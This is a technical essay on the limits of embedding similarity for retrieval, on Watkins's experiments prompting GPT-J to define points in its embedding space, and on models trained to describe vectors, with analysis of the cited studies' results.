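In his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar conveys almost no information until one specifies the respect in which they are similar. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by colour and shape, a pilot by weight and a passenger by owner, and none of these is the single correct comparison.

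An embedding can encode many aspects of a sentence at once, but cosine similarity combines them with fixed weights. The C-STS benchmark, which Ameet Deshpande and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests this with human ratings of the same pair of sentences under different conditions. In one pair, a basketball player shoots and a tennis player tosses a ball up to serve. The sentences are similar with respect to the motion of the ball but not its size. If an encoder receives only the sentences, the pair has a single cosine similarity, which can't match both ratings.

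One remedy is to tell the encoder which aspect of each sentence to compare, so that the vectors change with the aspect. This is impractical for a search engine, which would have to compute a new vector for every stored document whenever a user asked about a different aspect. Search engines usually add the instruction only to the query and leave the document vectors fixed. The query vector must then be close to the vectors of the documents that are relevant to the aspect the user cares about.

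### How many sets of documents a query can pick out

Fixed document vectors limit which sets of documents a query can return. Suppose four documents have two-dimensional vectors of length one, so the vectors lie on a circle. The two documents closest to any query are always next to each other on the circle. Of the six possible pairs, two consist of documents across from each other, and no query can return either of those pairs as its top two results.

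Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions are needed to avoid this problem. Their original argument has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each query and a column for each document. Enter +1 if the document is relevant and −1 if it isn't.
2. Make another table of the dot products between queries and documents. If the vectors have d numbers, this table has a rank of at most d, meaning that d rows are enough to build all the others by adding and scaling.
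3. For the search to work, each query needs a cut-off with the relevant documents above it and the rest below. Subtracting each row's cut-off from its scores gives the same signs as the first table and raises the rank by at most 1.
4. The sign rank is the lowest rank of any table with those signs, so d must be at least the sign rank minus 1.

This seems to imply that large collections need long vectors, but the sign rank depends on the number of relevant documents per query, k, and not on the size of the collection. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, give a short proof that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough. For k = 2, number the documents and give document j the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). A query vector then holds the coefficients of a polynomial, and its dot product with document j is the polynomial's value at j. To retrieve only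 documents 3 and 7, use

p(j) = −(j − 2.5)(j − 3.5)(j − 6.5)(j − 7.5)

This expression is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number, so five dimensions are enough to return any pair of documents from a collection of any size. *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves similar results for cosine and Euclidean distance.

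The difficulty is numerical precision, because j⁴ reaches about 6 × 10¹⁸ in a collection of 50,000 documents. Scaling the vectors to length one makes documents 49,999 and 50,000 practically identical, so any rounding error can swap them.

The later version of Weller and colleagues' paper therefore requires every relevant document to outscore every other document by at least 2γ, with all vectors at length one. Queries for different sets of documents must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of each. If N is the number of possible sets of k documents, this gives

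d ≥ log N / log(1 + 1/γ)

For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, Weller and colleagues' formula requires at least 12 dimensions for all pairs, 52 for all sets of 10 and 425 for all sets of 100. But a gap of 0.2 is impossible for all sets of 100. In the final version of their paper, Wang and colleagues showed that in a large collection the gap for sets of k documents can't exceed about 1/√k in any number of dimensions. For sets of 100 that limit is 0.1, and with that gap the formula requires at least 335 dimensions.

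In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of dimensions needed for a near-optimal gap grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents. For a fixed k, this number grows only logarithmically with the size of the collection, which helps explain how systems using vectors of about 1,000 numbers can search billions of items.

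### What training finds

Weller and colleagues also tested the limit by experiment. They assigned a vector to each document and to a query for every pair of documents, without deriving the vectors from text. They adjusted the vectors directly until each query returned its pair, and kept adding documents until this failed. It failed at 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 120 with 20 dimensions and 626 with 45 dimensions. Extending the curve from their results to 4,096 dimensions gave a limit of about 250 million documents, which they considered too few for web search.

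This experiment measures the limits of the training procedure rather than those of the space. In five dimensions, training failed at 14 documents, although the polynomial construction works for any number. Bangachev and colleagues succeeded in far fewer dimensions by replacing the InfoNCE loss with one computed separately for each query-document pair. Wang and colleagues set each query vector to the average of its relevant documents' vectors. This left fewer numbers to adjust, yet the number of dimensions they needed grew only logarithmically with the number of documents.

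Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a search task in very simple language. Its 50,000 documents are profiles of people and the things they like, and its 1,000 queries are questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each query has two right answers, both from one set of 46 profiles. Those profiles form 1,035 possible pairs, and the queries cover nearly all of them. A smaller version contains only the 46 profiles. The table shows the share of right answers that each model found.

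| Model | Representation | Top 2 of 46 profiles | Top 100 of 50,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | one vector, 4,096 numbers | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embedding | one vector, 3,072 numbers | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| Promptriever | one vector, 4,096 numbers | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | word counts | 97.8% | 93.6% |

BM25 does well because the query and the profile use the same word. When the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the small version fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3's fell by 39%.

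The number of dimensions can explain only part of the failure. Suppose each thing a person can like has a random vector, and a profile's vector is the sum of the vectors for its 48 likes. The profile's cosine with any one of them is about 1/√48, or 0.14. In 1,024 dimensions, the best of 50,000 unrelated profiles would also reach about 0.14, so the right profile could easily rank below it. In 4,096 dimensions, the number Promptriever has, the best unrelated profile would reach only about 0.07, yet Promptriever still misses more than 80% of the answers.

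S and colleagues attribute encoders' low scores on LIMIT to unfamiliar text and to a mismatch between the similarity encoders are trained to measure and the relevance LIMIT tests. When they trained a small Qwen3 encoder on some of the queries, the share of right answers that appeared in its top 10 for the remaining queries rose from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues had trained another encoder on similar data with different items, reached only 2.8%, and concluded that unfamiliar text was not the problem.

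Much of the rise to 40% may come from a shortcut. An encoder that had learned only which 46 profiles are ever correct answers would find 22% of the answers in its top 10 and all of them in its top 50. The trained encoder also found all of them in its top 50, but on a version of LIMIT with different items, it found none in its top 100. Training on questions about two items at once worked better, with 57% of the answers in the top 10 on LIMIT and 33% on the version with different items. But training on LIMIT made ordinary search worse. On MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, the share of answers in the top 100 fell from 63% to 38%.

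In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to look for the best possible vector for each query in 20 datasets. These vectors retrieved at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all the datasets, whereas real query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%. After training on BRIGHT, a Qwen3 encoder retrieved 98% of the right documents for its training queries but only 25% for new ones.

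This shows that the geometry rarely prevents a good result, but not that the document vectors are organised by meaning. Random vectors would pass the same test on LIMIT. In 768 dimensions, the average of two random unit vectors has a dot product of about 0.5 with each of them, and at most about 0.12 with any of 50,000 others. So a suitable query vector exists for every pair, but the query's words would not help an encoder find it.

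Wikum and colleagues also built a task that a small network could solve perfectly but that is extremely hard to learn from averages over the training data. Each document has a code, and each digit of the code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing one word in the query can change the right answers completely. The task is artificial, and a program that examines individual examples can solve it with ordinary linear algebra.

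### Several vectors per text, or reading both texts together

A multi-vector encoder keeps one vector for each token instead of combining them. The usual scoring rule, MaxSim, takes each query token, finds the document token with the highest dot product, and adds up these best scores:

score(Q, D) = Σ over q in Q of max over d in D of (q · d)

A profile that mentions quokkas can match the word "quokkas" fully, however many other things it lists. The score can also change if the two texts swap roles as query and document. In Wikum and colleagues' test, a trained GTE-ModernColBERT retrieved 99.8% of the answers to new LIMIT queries, while a trained Qwen3 encoder retrieved 6.8%. S and colleagues found that training such a model on LIMIT barely changed its results on MS MARCO.

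The advantage extends beyond LIMIT. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed search tasks for which the size of a single vector must grow exponentially, while several vectors need only polynomial growth. Single-vector encoders did poorly on their ANDOR benchmark and improved only slightly with training. But MaxSim can't represent every relationship either. *Quantifying and Expanding the Theoretical Capacity of Late-Interaction Retrieval Models* therefore proposes a signed version that can represent at least as much as any single-vector model.

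The main drawback of storing a vector for each token is the extra storage and computation. GTE-ModernColBERT uses 128 numbers per token, so a LIMIT profile of about 100 tokens takes 12,800 numbers, compared with 1,024 for the small Qwen3 encoder. An exact search also compares every query token with every document token (*Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity*, 2026). Compression and faster approximate searches reduce the storage and computation needed, but Clavié, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LIR*, still list efficiency and ease of use among the main obstacles.

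Multi-vector search is becoming easier to adopt. Hugging Face announced support for it in the widely used Sentence Transformers library (*Multi-Vector (Late Interaction) Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers*, 2026). Zhang, Kam and colleagues found that the token states inside existing single-vector encoders already work for this kind of matching, and improved results without new training (*Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, 2026).

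A model that reads the query and the document together avoids the limit, because it doesn't have to summarise the document before receiving the query. It can also compare two texts in the particular respect a user wants. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly.

However, such a model can't compute its scores in advance. To check every LIMIT query against every profile, it would have to read 50 million pairs. Search engines therefore use embeddings to find perhaps 100 candidates and have the slower model reorder them. The slower model can't recover a document that the embeddings missed, so if it reordered Promptriever's top 100 for LIMIT, it could find at most 18.9% of the right answers.

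## Asking a language model to define points in its own input space

A similarity score measures how close two vectors are but doesn't describe what either one represents. For that, a researcher can put a vector into a language model in place of a word and ask for a definition. Matthew Watkins did this between December 2023 and April 2024 with thousands of points in the input space of GPT-J. The model gave most random points one of a few vague definitions, such as "a person who is not a member of a group". Some points far from a word, by both cosine and Euclidean distance, got that word's definition, while much closer points didn't.

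### How the experiment works

Watkins gave GPT-J the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" and replaced the token embedding in the gap with a vector he chose, usually a non-token vector (a point that isn't the embedding of any token). He recorded GPT-J's continuation as its definition of that point. The model picked the most probable next token each time (a temperature of zero), so a given vector always got the same definition. With the embedding of " broccoli" in the gap, GPT-J produced "a vegetable with a green head and a stalk".

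The idea grew out of research on spelling. *Mapping the semantic void* recounts that Watkins had found a direction in the embedding space for each first letter, and that he subtracted the H direction from the embedding of " hatred". When he subtracted a small amount, the model still defined the result as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". With larger amounts the definition became circular ("a feeling of hatred"), and with still larger amounts it became a person who is not a member of a particular group. Random directions had the same effect, so spelling wasn't the cause.

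### Random points

Watkins then drew 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid of GPT-J's token embeddings. Nearly all of the token embeddings are at a distance of about 1 from the centroid.

| Distance from the centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | a person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 | a person who is a member of a group |
| about 1 | group membership, power, states of being, being able to do something |
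| 2 to 200 | also small, round or flat things, pieces of metal or cloth, holes, animals, plants |
| above 500 | a person who belongs to a group with some common characteristic |

Watkins described this pattern as a crude "ontology", a set of basic categories arranged in shells around the centroid. He was surprised that the definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well outside the region where the tokens are.

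The centroid's distance from the origin, 1.718, may explain part of this. A random point at distance t from the centroid is the centroid plus a random vector of length t. The two are nearly at right angles, so the point's cosine with the centroid is about

1.718 / √(1.718² + t²)

This is 0.86 at a distance of 1, but 0.33 at 5 and 0.17 at 10. Random points at token distance therefore consist mostly of the component that all tokens share, which may be why their definitions resemble the centroid's. Farther out, the random part dominates and the definitions vary more. The formula doesn't explain why the definitions become uniform again beyond 500.

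In *Mapping the semantic void III*, Watkins looked more closely at the region where the tokens are. He drew 1,000 random points between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid, and four themes accounted for 93.7% of the definitions:

- membership of groups (62.9%)
- being able or in a position to do something (13.4%)
- making something, such as a hole or a payment (10.5%)
- states of being (6.9%)

Specific definitions, like those of broccoli or transistors, almost never appeared. This is expected because a random point in this region has a centred cosine of only about 0.07 with even its nearest token. A researcher who labelled such a point with its nearest token would be choosing a word with almost no influence on how GPT-J defines the point.

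### Moving a token towards and away from the centroid

For *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), Watkins chose ten words that GPT-J defines well. He drew a straight line from the centroid through each word's embedding and prompted GPT-J to define points along it, out to a distance of 1,000. The table shows part of the line through " broccoli".

| Distance from the centroid | Definition |
|---|---|
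| 0 to 0.197 | a person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.512 | a person who is a member of the British Royal Family |
| 0.542 to 0.581 | a vegetable that is a member of the cabbage family |
| 0.896 to 0.996 (includes the token) | a vegetable with a green head and a stalk |
| 99.1 | a vegetable with a long stem and a head of flowers |
| 128.5 to 145.4 | a small, green, edible vegetable with a distinctive pungent odor and flavor |
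| 400 to 1,000 | a person who belongs to a group with a common characteristic |

The usual measures of closeness don't predict these definitions. The next table compares two of the points with the " broccoli" embedding, using GPT-J's typical distances.

| | Point at 0.512 | Point at 99.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance from " broccoli" | 0.5 | 98 |
| Cosine with " broccoli" | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Cosine after centring | 1 | 1 |
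| Definition | member of the Royal Family | vegetable |

The point at 0.512 is much closer to " broccoli" by both Euclidean distance and ordinary cosine, but GPT-J defines only the other point as a vegetable. Centred cosine can't distinguish the two points because they lie in the same direction from the centroid.

Other words followed a similar pattern. Most lost their original definition somewhere between 0.48 and 0.64 when moved toward the centroid, but kept it to distances of 100 or more when moved away. The change at those larger distances was often sudden. The model still defined " Transistor" as a device for amplifying signals at 126.42, but as a person in a group at 126.47.

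### Moving from one token to another

Watkins also divided the straight line between each pair of his ten words into ten steps. From " radio" to " laundry", the definitions ran as follows:

| Steps from " radio" | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | a broadcast medium that uses electromagnetic waves to convey information |
| 4 | a broadcast medium that is not a cable or satellite service |
| 5 | a broadcast station on an officially allocated frequency |
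| 6 | a place where people go to buy or sell things |
| 7 | a place where clothes are washed |
| 8 and 9 | to wash or cleanse by means of water |
| 10 | to wash or clean clothes |

In most pairs, the definition switched from one word to the other about halfway between them. Watkins had hoped for strange blends of the two concepts, but he found "a hard border" when he zoomed in on several of the boundaries. One of the few exceptions was a point between " Laos" and " trumpet", which the model defined as an instrument of the trumpet family "used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia".

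Some of this abruptness comes from recording only the most probable token at each step. If "broadcast" gradually falls from 51% to 49% probability as the first word while "place" rises from 49% to 51%, the written definition changes completely even though the model's probabilities have hardly changed. The same applies to the jump between 126.42 and 126.47 on the " transistor" line.

The probabilities themselves can change smoothly. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" in various proportions and put the mixtures into questions for Llama 3, Gemma, Mistral and other models. As the share of "bananas" grew, Llama 3's answer to whether the mixture was red moved gradually from yes to no, but it always answered that the mixture was a fruit. For mixtures of "cats" and "dogs", the answer to whether they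 were animals was always yes, while the answer to whether they meowed depended on the proportions. Across 50 pairs, the answers of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 changed more sharply than those of the other models.

Several models gave "green" as the most common colour of a mixture about halfway between apples and bananas. Marro and colleagues infer that the models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that green is a common second choice for both fruits. Suppose a model gives apples a 50% chance of being red, 40% green and 10% yellow, and gives bananas 50% yellow, 40% green and 10% red. Averaging these gives 40% green and 30% each for red and yellow, so green comes first even if the model represents no fruit between the two.

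Later layers may also suppress one of the two words. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied a technique that feeds a model a weighted mixture of the tokens it might have written next, instead of a single token. Over nearly a million steps, QwQ-32B's predictions after a mixture were usually almost the same as after the most heavily weighted token alone. The researchers also tested mixtures of 60% of one token and 40% of another with a different meaning. The model's internal states reflected both tokens in the first two or three layers, then increasingly reflected the heavier one.

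This resembles the switch between " radio" and " laundry" and suggests that the hard borders aren't only due to how Watkins recorded the definitions. The choice of words in each pair may also matter. Apples and bananas share most of their properties, so a model can answer many questions about a mixture without settling on one fruit, while almost no definition fits both a radio and laundry.

### Adding noise to a token

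In *Mapping the semantic void III*, Watkins added random vectors, or noise, to the embeddings of ten words to see what happens in all directions rather than along one chosen line. He used seven noise lengths from 0.1 to 4.6, with 100 random vectors of each length. At each length, he counted how many of the 100 resulting definitions still contained an obvious key word.

He ran two versions of the experiment. In one, he used the noisy vector as it was. In the other, he first moved the vector straight towards the centroid until it was as far from the centroid as the original token. This keeps every point on a sphere around the centroid, so only its direction from the centroid changes.

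A short calculation gives the expected distance between a token and its noisy version on this sphere. Let a be the token's position relative to the centroid, with length 1, and let n be noise of length s. In 4,096 dimensions the two are nearly at right angles, so a + n has a length of about √(1 + s²). Dividing by this length puts the point back on the sphere, and its centred cosine with the token is then

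a · (a + n) / √(1 + s²) = 1 / √(1 + s²)

For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2(1 − cosine), so the distance is

√(2(1 − 1/√(1 + s²)))

| Noise length | Distance by the formula | Average distance Watkins measured | Centred cosine by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.995 |
| 0.85 | 0.690 | 0.683 | 0.76 |
| 1.6 | 0.970 | 0.964 | 0.53 |
| 2.35 | 1.103 | 1.102 | 0.39 |
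| 3.1 | 1.177 | 1.215 | 0.31 |
| 3.85 | 1.224 | 1.250 | 0.25 |
| 4.6 | 1.255 | 1.271 | 0.21 |

The formula is within about 3% of every measurement. It assumes that the token is exactly 1 from the centroid, and distances between 0.97 and 1.04 would account for the remaining error. Watkins found it odd that the measured distances varied so little, with a standard deviation of only 0.012 for the longest noise. This also follows from the geometry, because the cosine between the token and the noise has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, which gives 0.012 for the distance.

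On the sphere, almost no trace of the original definition remained beyond a distance of 1, which corresponds to a centred cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. When the noisy vectors were not moved back to the sphere, traces survived even with the longest noise, where the centred cosine is only 0.21. The two versions of a noisy vector lie in the same direction from the centroid, so the definition depends on distance from the centroid as well as direction. Ordinary cosine is also misleading. With noise of length 4.6, the vector on the sphere has a cosine of about 0.80 with the token and the version left off the sphere only about 0.40, but the version left off the sphere keeps traces of the definition.

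All these results fit a rough rule that GPT-J loses a word's definition when the part of the vector specific to that word shrinks to about half its normal size. Moving towards the centroid shrinks this part directly, and most definitions disappeared between 0.48 and 0.64. Halfway between two tokens, each word's part is half its normal size, and this is where the definition switches. On the sphere, the part's size equals the centred cosine, which is 0.5 at a distance of 1. Without the move back to the sphere, the part keeps its full size however much noise surrounds it. The rule is only approximate because it is based on ten words and counts of key words, and it does not explain why definitions also fail far from the centroid.

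Definitions of random points are also stable, at least over short distances. Watkins added noise to points with a variety of definitions, and most kept exactly the same definition when the noise had a length of 0.1. This is only weak evidence that the definitions are meaningful, because noise of that length barely changes the direction of a point at a distance of 1 from the centroid (the centred cosine between the original and noisy points is 0.995).

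### Layer normalisation

Several readers suggested that the strange definitions come from layer normalisation, a step that puts vectors on a standard scale. For a vector x, it computes

LN(x) = γ (x − x̄) / σ + β

where x̄ is the mean of the vector's own numbers and σ is their standard deviation. The model learns γ and β, which hold one multiplier and one constant for each position. Without them, the vector (1, 2, 3) becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and so does (10, 20, 30). Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe this as removing the part of the vector that is equal in all positions and then scaling the rest to a fixed length, √d for a vector of d numbers. Every vector therefore ends up on a sphere before γ and β adjust it.

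*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) explains that modern language models normalise a vector just before each main step of a layer, and that multiplying the vector by a positive number doesn't change the normalised result. This may account for an odd finding in the first post. GPT-J defined the origin as a member of a group, but its definitions of points only 0.05 from the origin were as varied as those of much longer vectors. Layer normalisation greatly enlarges these short vectors, so their directions still affect the model's output.

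Length can still have an effect because the model doesn't discard the original vector. Each step computes an output f from the normalised vector and adds it to the unnormalised one:

x ← x + f(LN(x))

Suppose f adds a signal of length 1 at right angles to x. If x has length 2, like an ordinary GPT-J token, the signal is 1/√5, or 45%, of the new vector's length. If x has length 100, the signal is only 1%, and the next normalisation shrinks it along with the rest of the vector.

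Jacob Drori used this to explain the vague definitions of very long vectors, in a comment on *Mapping the semantic void II*. His account involves attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another:

1. At the position of the gap, one attention head finds the word "definition" earlier in the prompt and adds a signal that marks the gap as the thing to define.
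2. At the end of the prompt, a later head searches for this signal and copies the information needed for the definition.
3. If the vector in the gap is extremely long, normalisation reduces the signal to almost nothing.
4. The later head finds no marked position, so GPT-J produces a vague definition that doesn't depend on the vector.

Drori wrote that he had not checked any of this and that the details might be completely wrong. The general mechanism has some support. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* found that internal states in GPT-2-XL grow about 4.5% longer with each layer. Its main explanation is that layer normalisation makes old signals hard to cancel but easy to outweigh with slightly larger new ones. According to Hugging Face, GPT-J has 28 layers. If its states grew at the same rate, they would become only about 3.4 times as long, far too little to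 outweigh a vector that starts 100 times longer than normal.

Drori's account could explain the vague definitions far from the centroid, but not those near it. The centroid is only slightly shorter than a typical token, so it is not an unusual vector for layer normalisation. The 1,000 random points in the region of the tokens also have a normal length of about 2, yet nearly all got vague definitions. These vectors contain almost nothing specific to any word, but they don't crowd anything out.

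Researchers could test Drori's account directly by recording which positions the later attention heads attend to as the vector grows. If the account is right, the heads should stop attending to the gap at about the distance where the definition fails. Researchers could also hold the divisor σ at its value for the ordinary token and see whether the definition fails at a different distance.

### A default answer when there is no word to define

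Watkins first thought layer normalisation was a plausible cause, but changed his mind after he left the gap in the prompt empty. The prompt then contained only ordinary tokens and no vector of unusual length, yet GPT-J still produced a definition about a person who is a member of a group. In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, he argues that this rules out a central role for layer normalisation.

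The result shows that a vague definition doesn't require an unusual vector. A vector's unusualness could still cause one, because the model can be left without a word to define either when the prompt contains no word or when the model can't use the vector in its place. If GPT-J has a default answer for such cases, both should lead to it. Drori had already suggested that at both extremes the model is in effect defining a token that isn't there, so the empty prompt fits his account better than Watkins allowed.

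At distances of about 140 to 214 on the line through " transistor", GPT-J gave the same definition, word for word, as it did for the empty gap. Both were defined as a member of a group of people "who share a common characteristic or trait".

At some points, GPT-J seems to complete its default answer, "a person who is a member of", with information left over from the word. At 123.5 on the line through " Laos", it gave "a person who is a member of the Communist Party of Laos". At 0.479 on the line through " London", it gave a member of the royal family of England, Scotland or Wales. But it also gave a royal family on the " broccoli" line, which has no such connection with the word, so a definition can be specific without being informative about the vector.

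Tokens that a model has barely learned provide another test, because they are ordinary input but have little meaning to the model. When Watkins asked GPT-3 to define " SolidGoldMagikarp", it described a person who is not a member of the dominant culture. For " davidjl", another such token, it gave "a person who is not a Jew". Watkins took these answers as a sign that the tokens lie at unusual distances from GPT-3's centroid, though nobody outside OpenAI could measure those distances. GPT-3 could also be giving a default answer for such tokens, which would explain the results without any assumption about distance.

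The default definition probably arises partly from always choosing the most probable token, as a commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* suggested. Suppose that when GPT-J has no word to define, it starts its definition with "a person" 10% of the time and with each of thousands of other phrases less often. At temperature zero, every definition then starts with "a person", although the other beginnings have a combined probability of 90%. Each later word is also an obvious continuation of the words before it. For example, "Church" easily follows "member of the", and only a few names follow "Church of". The result can be a very specific sentence that nobody would have expected as a whole.

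Sampling at higher temperatures would show how much this matters. The evidence so far comes from GPT-4's base model, the version before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. Watkins gave it a definition of the empty gap that began "a person who is not a member of the Church" and let it continue at a temperature of 0.5. Over 30% of the continuations named the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and almost all the others named the Church of England. But a temperature of 0.5 still favours likely words, turning odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1.

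### Changing the prompt

Near the centroid, the definition a model gives for a point changes with the way it is asked. If the point had a meaning of its own, different prompts should give roughly the same definition. Watkins compared his original prompt with two others for points at a distance of 0.1 from the centroid.

| Prompt | Usual definition |
|---|---|
| A typical definition of '…' is | a person who is not a member of a group |
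| According to the dictionary, '…' means | "to be" or "to become" (about 90%) |
| According to the Oxford English Dictionary, '…' means | "to be" or "to have" (about 95%) |

A small change to the prompt can reverse the definition. GPT-J defined the centroid as a person who is not a member of a group when the prompt used "is", but as a person who is a member of a group when it used "would be". The prompt evidently influences these answers more than the vector does.

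The prompts agree better from a distance of about 1.1 outward, where all three produced many of the same themes, including small objects, holes, religious groups and states of being. Watkins took this as evidence that the categories come from the space and not from the prompt. However, all three prompts call for a dictionary definition, and many of the answers resemble entries in old dictionaries, such as a small piece of wood or metal "used for striking or hammering". A different kind of sentence would be a better test. One commenter suggested a story in which a character sees the unknown thing and recognises it.

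GPT-4's base model was similarly sensitive to wording when Watkins left the gap empty. It answered "a person who is not a member of the clergy" to eleven differently worded prompts, including "According to the dictionary", but answered "to make a hole in something" to "According to my dictionary". No vector changed between these prompts, so the different answer came from the wording alone.

### The same definitions in other models

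In April 2024, Watkins repeated the experiment with fifteen other open models: two sizes of GPT-2, seven of Pythia, four versions of OpenLLaMA, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. He drew 50 random points at each of several distances. The most common theme in the definitions overall was belonging or not belonging to a group. Counting GPT-J, nine of the sixteen models produced exactly "a person who is not a member of the clergy", and eight used identical words to define some point as a non-member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

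Distances from the centroid aren't directly comparable between models. The average token is 0.17 from the centroid in Mistral 7B and 3.39 in the smallest GPT-2, so a point at distance 1 is nearly six times as far out as an average token in Mistral, but less than a third as far out as one in GPT-2. Watkins adjusted the range of distances for models whose tokens weren't at a distance close to 1, but anyone comparing his results across models should still divide each distance by that model's average.

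The models also differ in how they normalise. Mistral and OpenLLaMA use RMSNorm, which, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) explains, does not subtract the mean but still scales every vector to a fixed length. The models that do subtract the mean gave similar definitions, so the subtraction is probably not important here. The scaling may matter, because all of these models do it.

With an empty gap, at least 13 of the 16 models gave a definition about being or not being a member of something, which supports the idea of a default answer. But a single default for every vector a model can't use doesn't explain all the results, because the model's definitions of the centroid and the empty gap would then match. Pythia 2.8B defined its centroid as "a thing that is not a thing" and the empty gap as a person outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Pythia 6.9B defined its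 centroid as a small, delicate piece of wood, bone or metal. At very large distances, five models (both sizes of GPT-2 and the three largest Pythias) produced nonsense and stray punctuation instead of a vague definition, so the response to an unusable vector depends on the model.

Watkins saw the agreement between models as a sign of an unexpected universal structure that he could not explain. A more ordinary possibility is that the models had similar training text. GPT-J and all the Pythia models were trained on the same collection, the Pile, and the other models were also trained largely on English web text. If dictionaries and similar texts often define a word as a person who is not a member of some group, models trained on them would learn similar defaults without arranging their input spaces in the same way. Watkins doubted that the training text could explain some of the themes. Communist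 parties appeared far more often than any other kind of party, and he never saw the American Democrats or Republicans. But "a member of the Communist Party" is a stock phrase, so "Communist" could be the most likely word there even if the text mentions other parties more often.

### What a definition is evidence of

The experiments measure how a model responds to a vector in a particular prompt. This is informative for token embeddings, because training shaped how the model treats " broccoli" across millions of sentences. Training never used the random points between tokens, so nothing ensures that the model responds to them sensibly. Its definition of such a point can reflect the prompt, a default answer or the selection of the most likely word, rather than a meaning stored at that point.

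Asking several questions would help separate these possibilities. If GPT-J treats the point at 0.512 on the " broccoli" line as a member of the Royal Family, its answers should also tend to be that the thing has parents and can't be eaten. Marro and colleagues' questions about fruit and colour are closer to such a test than a single definition is. Comparing the vector with the empty gap would help too. If a vector gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as no word at all, its definition contains almost no information about the vector.

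A non-token vector can still work as a word if someone trains it to. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) adds a new word to a model's vocabulary, uses it in ordinary sentences and adjusts only that word's vector until the model responds as intended. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. Finding a useful vector takes training, and Watkins's 1,000 random draws near the tokens produced almost nothing except generic definitions.

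## Language models built or adapted to describe vectors

Nobody had trained GPT-J to describe the vectors that Watkins gave it, so its definitions could have come from the prompt or from a default answer. Other researchers train a model on vectors whose meaning they already know, hoping it will then describe unfamiliar ones correctly. These models produce far more detailed descriptions, but a language model can write a convincing description of almost anything, so a fluent answer is no evidence that its content came from the vector.

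### Describing films that don't exist

*Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Embedding Language Model (ELM), built to describe vectors that represent films. ELM mainly adds an adapter, a small network that converts a film's vector into a vector in the input space of Google's language model PaLM 2. The converted vector replaces the film's title in a prompt, such as a request for a plot summary.

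To produce training examples, the researchers gave film titles to a larger version of PaLM 2 and had it write summaries, reviews, comparisons and other texts for 24 tasks. ELM learned to produce the same texts from the films' vectors, without the titles. The researchers first trained only the adapter, then the adapter and the language model together. Training did not converge without the first stage.

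The film vectors came from an encoder that had processed plot descriptions and reviews, so the researchers checked ELM's text automatically by running it through the same encoder and taking the cosine between the new vector and the original. They also had 100 people rate the texts from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Cosine with the original vector | Rated fit with the plot | Rated quality |
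|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a film | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Interpolate between two films | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| List similarities between two films | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Explain what a film shares with a near neighbour | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Most tasks did well on both measures, but the two can give very different results. People gave the lists of similarities poor ratings despite a cosine of 0.86, and gave high ratings to the task with the lowest cosine of the 24. The automatic check is also bad at detecting wrong details. In Adeola's study, texts with one false fact had an average cosine of 0.99 with the originals.

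ELM can also describe films that don't exist. The researchers took the point halfway between *Forrest Gump* and another film, had ELM describe it, and encoded the description. ELM's descriptions were closer to the halfway point than those of GPT-4 and the larger PaLM 2, which worked from text alone. Descriptions were somewhat less close for points farther from both films.

No real film exists at such a point, so the researchers had only the cosine to go by. Suppose two films' vectors have the same length and a cosine of c with each other. The halfway point then has a cosine with each film of

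√((1 + c)/2)

If c is 0.7, this is 0.92, so a description of *Forrest Gump* that ignored the other film could score almost as well as one that blended the two.

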